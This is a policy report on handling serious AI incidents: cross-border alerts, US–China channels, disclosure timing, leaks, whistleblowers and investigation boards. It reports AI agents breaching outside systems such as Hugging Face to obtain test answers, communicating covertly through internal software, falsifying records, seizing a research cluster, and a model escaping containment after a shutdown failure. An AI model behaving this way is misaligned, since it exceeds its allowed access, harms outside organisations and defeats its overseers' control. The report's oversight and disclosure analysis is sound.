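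Neither convention deals with the secrecy that had contributed to the accident. The reactor's control rods had graphite sections that could briefly speed up the reaction when operators lowered the rods to stop it. Tests at another Soviet plant had revealed this in 1983. The designers wrote to other plants and promised changes but did not make them, and the warning was never added to the operating instructions. The first report by the IAEA's safety advisers, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account and mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, the advisers concluded that the operators at Chernobyl had not known about the flaw when they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

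In 1989 plant operators addressed some of this themselves by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and keep the reports confidential. The AI equivalent of the control rods would be a known fault in a model or monitoring tool that the foreign companies running it do not know about. A lab should therefore check that a safety warning has reached the people operating the system in every country, not only their head office.

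### When an AI incident should go abroad

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The first test is whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event then call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and the developer's loss of control. The idea comes from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report. Other incidents can qualify if they are severe and several countries must cooperate to contain them. A near-miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere leads to an alert instead, so that others can look for the same problem.

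Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten real or constructed incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It also groups small incidents that have a common cause, which the current European and Californian rules do not.

The method can show where a rule is ambiguous, but not how often it would be wrong in practice. The July intrusion would probably have required immediate escalation if "loss of developer control" includes agents that operate outside their test for several days before anyone notices. But the framework assigned only an alert to a case in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, so other readers might have assigned only an alert to the July intrusion too. The rule for grouping incidents would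 have been useful that summer, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents that might have seemed minor on their own.

A lab needs a simpler rule for the first hour. It should warn people in another country if its agents may have entered systems there, if it can't confirm that an escaped agent has stopped, or if someone there needs to act to limit the harm. The lab should tell affected companies directly, but it should normally ask its own government to contact the foreign one. It can include that request in any report it has to make at home.

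In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met to discuss how to prepare for serious incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports support at the meeting for shared international collections of incident records, which could reveal a pattern across countries. These collections would help group related incidents, but they are too slow for responding to an agent that is still active.

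### Agreements drafted in advance

The London think tank Chatham House recommends writing agreements before a crisis, so that governments do not have to negotiate from nothing. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases that warm the climate. Negotiators had a draft ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The nuclear conventions also fit this argument, since the IAEA had published guidelines on notification and assistance before Chernobyl. Governments ignored much of that work until the accident, then turned it into treaties within five months.

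According to Chatham House, a useful draft fixes the main duties and wording in advance, has parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and relies on existing bodies to enforce it. Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI institutes, because these institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading labs.

A lab can do the same on a smaller scale by signing a short agreement with one or two foreign institutes. The agreement should name a contact at each end, set rules for storing and passing on information, specify who pays, and include an unclassified description of the kinds of help each might request. The lab and the institutes could then test it once a year with an invented incident, since an untested agreement may contain an unworkable rule.

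### The channel between the US and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's government confirmed this the next day, using the term "AI" instead of "SI". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

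Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China incident channel or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said that if one country's models caused a serious incident, its government could use the channel to warn the other quickly.

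The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American lab's AI agents enter a Chinese ministry's network. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect US intelligence and retaliate. The American side could use the channel to tell them quickly that a company's test had gone wrong, which network addresses the agents were using and how to block them. The ministry could check those addresses against its own logs, so it would not have to rely entirely on the American account.

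The two governments could borrow a definition from the Cold War. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Including unexplained incidents lets a government call before it knows the cause. An AI version could cover any agent that may have entered the other country's government, military or essential service systems without being instructed to.

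A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff might make a refusal less likely. For the wider talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls kept off the agenda. Talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled, and the paper recommends that both countries now send real technical experts along with senior officials.

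Political support for going further is limited. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the US to shape the discussion. It also argues that the Hugging Face intrusion made regular communication more important. An alert channel is compatible with both positions because it only requires each side to pass on facts.

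### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no government, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. President Emmanuel Macron had made faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents one of his three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

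The signatories promised to share such alerts, to build ways to shut systems down, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considers the document too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not.

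The nuclear notification convention also lacks penalties, but it lists what a notice must contain. The Paris signatories could add such a list without negotiating a new treaty. They would need to agree on a one-page form, a contact in each country and company who can be reached at night, and a rule on whether recipients may pass an alert to countries that have not signed.

### Where the comparison with viruses fails

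The SARS laboratories could share samples because the virus was not a trade secret or a strategic asset. Many hospitals had SARS patients, so no single laboratory controlled the evidence. In a control incident, the AI lab may hold the only copy of the model and most of the records. The model's weights can be worth billions of dollars. A foreign government may also be more interested in acquiring the ability that caused the incident than in preventing another one.

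Cooperation on viruses has also broken down when someone saw commercial value in them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The Rotterdam laboratory that had helped identify SARS identified another deadly coronavirus, MERS, in a sample from Saudi Arabia, and in 2012 it applied for a related patent. A Saudi official said the patent application slowed the response to MERS, but the laboratory denied this. GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders, lists commercial rights, unclear rules and the pressure to publish first among the obstacles to sharing data about MERS. The selective release of the bird flu papers failed partly because there was no international system for sharing the details.

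Export controls are another obstacle. The US can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign citizen as an export, even within the US. EconoTimes reports that China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to keep AI from escaping control. A lab's lawyers should decide in advance which kinds of warning need no licence, because nobody will have time to apply for one during an incident.

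The SARS network's methods can still work if labs share observations but not their models. Suppose one lab finds that its agents falsify their own records when a test seems impossible. It could send a harmless test to labs and institutes in several countries, which would each run it on their own models and post the results on a private site. A daily half-hour call would be enough to compare them. Members could adopt the SARS network's rules from 2003, under which they would use one another's data only for this problem, ask the source before passing anything on, and publish the result under all their names.

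The test would need checking first, since a task that reveals a dangerous ability could also teach people how to use it. The members would also have to trust one another's reports, and a lab could hide a bad result. An outsider could reduce this risk by watching the test run, without seeing the model's weights.

Starting with allied countries would be easiest, but it might leave out the people with the best evidence. The laboratories in Beijing and Guangdong were closest to the source of SARS, but they joined the WHO's network only in April, after the network had found the virus. If a Chinese company's servers hold the clearest record of what an AI agent did, the company's engineers need a version of the problem they can work on, even if they see nothing else.

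## Telling staff and the public, and ending the secrecy

Most employees and customers of an AI lab can't help stop an escaped agent, so it is reasonable to tell them after the people who can. But if the lab waits too long, it may miss evidence that some employees have but nobody has asked them for, and reporters will piece together an account without the lab's help.

### What to say at each stage

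| Stage | Employees | Users | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | That there is an incident, what to stop doing, and whom to tell if they have seen anything odd | Anything they must do to protect themselves | Nothing yet, unless outsiders are at risk or the news is already out |
| Once the agent has stopped, or after 24 hours if it hasn't | What the lab is about to announce | Whether the incident affects their data or service | An outline of what happened, what the lab doesn't know, and the time of the next update |
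| During the investigation | Findings that change how they work | Changes to the product | Dated additions and corrections |
| Afterwards | The final report, and a meeting where they can question it | The final report | The final report, with a list of what it leaves out |

The first message to staff is also a way to search for evidence. At OpenAI, a company-wide question on 5 July about agents exchanging messages might have led another team to report what it had seen in May.

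Users mostly want to know whether the incident affects them. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI did not say whether its own customers were affected. In its August account, it reported that the events did not affect customers' data or its products. If the company already knew this in July, it could have added a sentence saying so.

Each statement should give the time and separate what the lab has confirmed from what it suspects. It also helps to say how much of the evidence the lab has reviewed, which is more informative than calling the findings "preliminary". A statement might read: "As of 14:00 UTC, we have confirmed that an agent from our test entered one company's systems. We think it was looking for test answers, but we have read only a tenth of its records. We don't know whether it entered other systems. We will give another update by 20:00."

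### The hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island

Uncertainty is harder to explain when the lab's own experts disagree. In 1979, a similar disagreement among experts led people near a damaged nuclear reactor to spend a weekend fearing an explosion that could not have happened.

On 28 March, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. That morning, the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control. A few hours later, he said the situation was more complex than the plant's owner had first led the state to believe.

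Hydrogen from the damaged fuel had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. By Saturday 31 March, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) headquarters near Washington feared that radiation was splitting the cooling water and adding oxygen to the bubble. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, and his colleagues estimated that the mixture could become explosive within days.

That evening, the Associated Press, citing NRC sources, reported that the bubble could explode in as little as two days. Harold Denton, whom President Jimmy Carter had sent to the plant, told reporters that there was no near-term danger and that he and headquarters did not disagree. But the argument was still going on when Carter arrived at the plant on Sunday.

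The alarming estimate was based on a chemistry mistake. It had not properly allowed for the extra hydrogen in this type of reactor's cooling water, which combines with any free oxygen under radiation to form water. Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the site, doubted the estimate, and on Sunday specialists at reactor manufacturers and naval reactor laboratories confirmed that oxygen could not build up. Consulting outsiders did not guarantee a correct answer, since some of the experts the NRC had asked on Saturday had supported the wrong one.

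The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, reported that the NRC knew by late Sunday afternoon that there was no danger of an explosion. The NRC did not tell the public or the governor that day. On Monday, Denton said that the bubble was shrinking and called the earlier estimates too conservative, though they were in fact wrong. More than 100,000 people left the area during the crisis. Many of them left on Friday, after the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, so the bubble explains only some of the departures.

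The NRC could have defended keeping the argument private for one more day if the story had not come out. Once it had, Denton could have said: "Our engineers disagree about whether oxygen is building up. Neither group expects an explosion tonight. We are asking reactor specialists and will tell you what they find tomorrow." That statement would have alarmed people more than his denial on Saturday did, but it would have prepared them for the correction.

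By then, the White House had made Denton the only source of information on the reactor's condition. This stopped some of the contradictions, but it couldn't stop staff in Washington from talking. US emergency planners now also use joint information centres, where press officers from every organisation involved work together and check facts before anyone publishes. Each organisation still speaks about its own affairs.

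A lab and the company its agents entered could do this with a shared fact sheet and an hour's notice of each other's statements. OpenAI and Hugging Face nearly did this in late July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report and published seven points of its own alongside it.

Organisations can also agree on something false, as the Coast Guard and BP did in 2010 when both put the Gulf oil leak at no more than 1,000 barrels a day. The independent reviewer should therefore read each important statement before it goes out, and be able to insist that it mention any serious disagreement.

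### OpenAI's disclosures from 21 July to 26 August

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering it, and then added to its account for five weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI added or revised |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test |
| 28 July | The name of the exploited software, and the agents' use of accounts on four other services. The "pre-release model" was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release |
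| 29 July | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research were helping with the investigation |
| 4 August | Two outside partners that test its models had also had incidents, which OpenAI (2026) described in a separate post |
| Early August | The agents had used internal software as a message board |
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | Staff had missed warning signs since May, the agents had taken over a research cluster at OpenAI, and they may have had a second motive |

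Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives some of the figures that became public only in the August report. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI put dated updates at the top of the original announcement. This makes the changes easy to follow, but the old text is still underneath, so a reader who skips the updates will see the misleading phrase "pre-release model" uncorrected.

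The company was too confident about the models' motive. On 21 July it wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were focused on solving the test, although it had known of the connection for only a day. The outside investigators later reached a different view, so the company would have done better to call this a first impression. It also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, without mentioning that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

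The long gaps between updates left room for rumour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro reported that by 25 July OpenAI was complaining of "speculative details". Even a promise to publish an update every Tuesday would have helped.

Announcing early was still the right decision. Anthropic and Meta reported their own incidents within weeks, and OpenAI's announcement probably prompted some of the checking that led to those reports. OpenAI also gave up little secrecy, because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

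The announcement carried some risk. OpenAI withheld the name of the software with the unrepaired flaw, but described its function in enough detail for a specialist to narrow it down to a few products. Calling it "a third-party product we run internally" would have been safer for that first week.

The company was harmed as well. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that it was costing OpenAI millions. Two days after the announcement, members of Congress introduced two bills on advanced AI, one of which would let federal officials shut systems down in an emergency. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the business professor Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where a company often finds a defect before customers or regulators can see it. Recall systems need both an incentive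 to come forward and a penalty for failing to act. Most of the harm to OpenAI probably came from the intrusion itself, and would have been greater if somebody else had revealed the company's part in it.

### The September pause and the disclosure deadlines

OpenAI was slower to disclose an incident in Australia. In June, its agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and the company learned of this in August. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, OpenAI notified him only on 10 September, through a general government email inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach on 23 September.

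Officials can be secretive too. When OpenAI's agents turned out to have hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that the company had sent it a report but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the EU's reporting deadline.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and set deadlines for disclosing future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then review it. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organisations, have no fixed limit. Legal and security obligations can also delay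 the details, though OpenAI may publish an early notice. Employees who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

The right to appeal is useful because the people who notice a problem often don't control the announcement. But the deadlines are weakest for incidents that harm outsiders. The Australian breach would probably have gone on the slowest track. A lab needs a separate deadline for telling the victim, regardless of how long the investigation takes. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su, who called the process internal and voluntary but a step in the right direction.

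OpenAI soon had to use the procedure. On 20 September a research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was a broader step than the August pause, which Forlini had reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI published an incident report within a week.

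In that unusually frank report, OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the written argument that the experiment was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the internet, and that staff had been confused about whether to stop the run. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, points out that OpenAI explained its network repairs in much more detail than its repairs to the shutdown system. He also asks whether the lab that lost control should alone decide when to restart. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A lab in this position could show its independent reviewer the evidence before restarting and publish whether the reviewer agreed.

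### When information leaks

Under the earlier assumptions, a secret known to twenty people is more likely than not to leak within a year, so the plan should cover how to respond to a leak.

The lab should quickly confirm whatever is true and harmless, and correct what is wrong. But it should choose a few subjects in advance, such as attack methods and victims' names, on which it never comments either way. If a spokesperson denied false stories about these subjects and declined to comment on true ones, people would soon learn that "no comment" meant a story was true.

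If a leaked detail is still dangerous, the spokesperson can ask the news outlet to leave it out, explaining who could use it and when it will be safe to publish. Many editors will listen to such a narrow request. Meanwhile, the responders should assume that attackers have the detail, cancel any exposed logins, warn the people at risk and release any available fix.

Looking for the source of a leak is reasonable if someone has passed on a working exploit, but harder to justify if someone has told a reporter that the safety team can't keep up with its data. That second kind of leak can help oversight. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) repeated a quotation in *Time* magazine from an unnamed OpenAI employee, who had contrasted the public's view of the July intrusion as a warning shot with related incidents inside the company. He used it in a list of questions for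 OpenAI to answer.

An employee who sees a colleague questioned over such a remark may withhold the next warning. Someone outside the incident response should therefore run any inquiry, under a written scope that names the dangerous detail. Investigators should not search for employees' contacts with regulators or the press about other subjects.

### Employees who report concerns

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer in another department would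 have to rely on older laws that protect people who report suspected lawbreaking. Officials did not think the July intrusion met the law's threshold for an incident report, so someone who had warned about it beforehand might have had trouble showing that the danger was catastrophic.

Federal law adds some protection. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People may also disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Classified information has to go through separate channels, such as an agency's inspector general. None of these laws reliably protects someone who talks to a reporter. Every agreement the lab has people sign before telling them about the incident should list the permitted channels, because a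 frightened employee probably won't look them up.

Some employees will go to reporters anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

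Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are, and some of the people Mills spoke to worked outside the two companies. But the article gave attackers no method, and the public learned from it about a disagreement that affects them. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both companies answered the concern instead of attacking the people who raised it, which is a good example of how to respond to a leak. They should still find out whether those employees had raised the concern internally first, and what answer they got.

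### What a listed lab must tell investors

A lab with publicly traded shares, as Anthropic has had since November 2026, also has duties to investors. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

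The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems. If OpenAI had been publicly traded in July, it would have had to decide whether the intrusion was material, because the agents had taken over part of its network. The rule might not apply if an agent harmed only other companies, but the lab still could not mislead investors about the incident.

The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. A third can add up to 60, but only in extraordinary circumstances and only for national security. The lab should ask immediately, normally through the FBI, because the four-day deadline still applies while it waits for an answer. A delay applies only to the filing, so a victim or a reporter can still reveal the incident.

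People generally can't trade the lab's shares if they know about a material incident before the public does. This includes outside experts, so the lab should put the ban in their agreements and tell them when it ends.

### Ending each restriction

Restrictions can outlast their reasons, as the CIA's did before the Bay of Pigs. Once the first emergency is over, each restriction needs an expiry date and a named person who must justify any renewal in writing. The independent reviewer should receive the justification and be able to object. The dates below are suggestions.

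| Information | When the restriction ends | Who must justify renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a software flaw | 30 days after a repair is available | Operations chief |
| Victims' names | When each victim agrees, or the law requires publication | Liaison officer |
| Transcripts without dangerous details | 90 days after containment | Planning chief |
| Training details that explain the behaviour | One year after containment | Head of research |
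| The lab's own mistakes | On publication of the final report | Chief executive |
| Dangerous scientific content | No automatic end, but a review every six months | A vetted outside specialist |

Dangerous science is exempt from automatic expiry because a forgotten date could release something harmful. In the other categories, the restriction should end even if somebody forgets the date, because otherwise busy people will let every secret continue. Once a restriction expires, people who have the information may share it, and the lab needs a new reason to refuse a request for it. The lab need not post the whole file online.

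The lab should publish its final report by a date it announces in the first week. The report should include what the lab knew at each point, corrections to its earlier statements, and a list of the subjects it is still withholding, with a reason and a review date for each. If a trial or criminal investigation delays one chapter, the lab can publish the rest.

### Boards that investigate accidents

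A lab that commissions its own review can choose which questions the review covers, as OpenAI did in its agreement with METR. A board with legal powers would take that choice away from the lab. The United States has long had such a board for transport accidents.

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a plane crash, the people who best understand the aircraft often work for the company that built it. Under its party system, the NTSB invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to supply technical staff, who work in groups led by an NTSB investigator and see the factual evidence. These organizations can't send lawyers or insurers, and can't release information about the investigation without permission. They may submit their own analysis, but the board alone decides the probable cause. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the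 company published incomplete information about the crash.

The system has a built-in conflict of interest because the parties expect lawsuits over the same accident. A 2000 RAND study recommended that the NTSB use independent experts more. The investigations are also slow. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, but a final report often takes more than a year.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a weaker attempt to do the same for computer security. A 2021 executive order created it to investigate complex failures and recommend improvements, according to DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). It produced at least one tough report, in 2024, blaming avoidable mistakes at Microsoft for letting hackers linked to China read US officials' email. But it depended on companies' cooperation, and some of its members worked for technology firms.

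The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law and let two-thirds of its members start an investigation themselves. Congress did not pass it. In January 2025, DHS dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later called for the board to be brought back (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*). Herr (2024) had argued in Senate testimony that the board was not yet in its final form, and noted that the first US body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s.

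In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Its membership rules closely follow the NTSB's.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Bill |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five years | Up to 20 officials and private experts | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five years |
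| Can demand evidence | Yes | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| Subject | Transport accidents | Major cyber incidents | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near-misses |
| Decides legal blame | No | No | No |

The figure of 20 members comes from PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*. Subpoenas would let Markey's board investigate companies that don't want outside investigators. Keeping the investigation separate from legal blame might encourage engineers to speak frankly, though a victim could still sue using evidence from other sources. The main weakness is the list of subjects the board could investigate. It is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, and the Australian breach would not qualify because it affected a foreign government's system. Harm to any outside organisation would be a better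 test.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another proposal from November. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that month (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). House Democrats have since signalled that they will investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again. The president could also veto a bill that does pass.

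Until a board exists, a lab can copy the party system by contract. The lab's engineers would supply evidence and correct technical errors, its lawyers would stay out of the working groups, and the outside investigators would determine and publish the cause.
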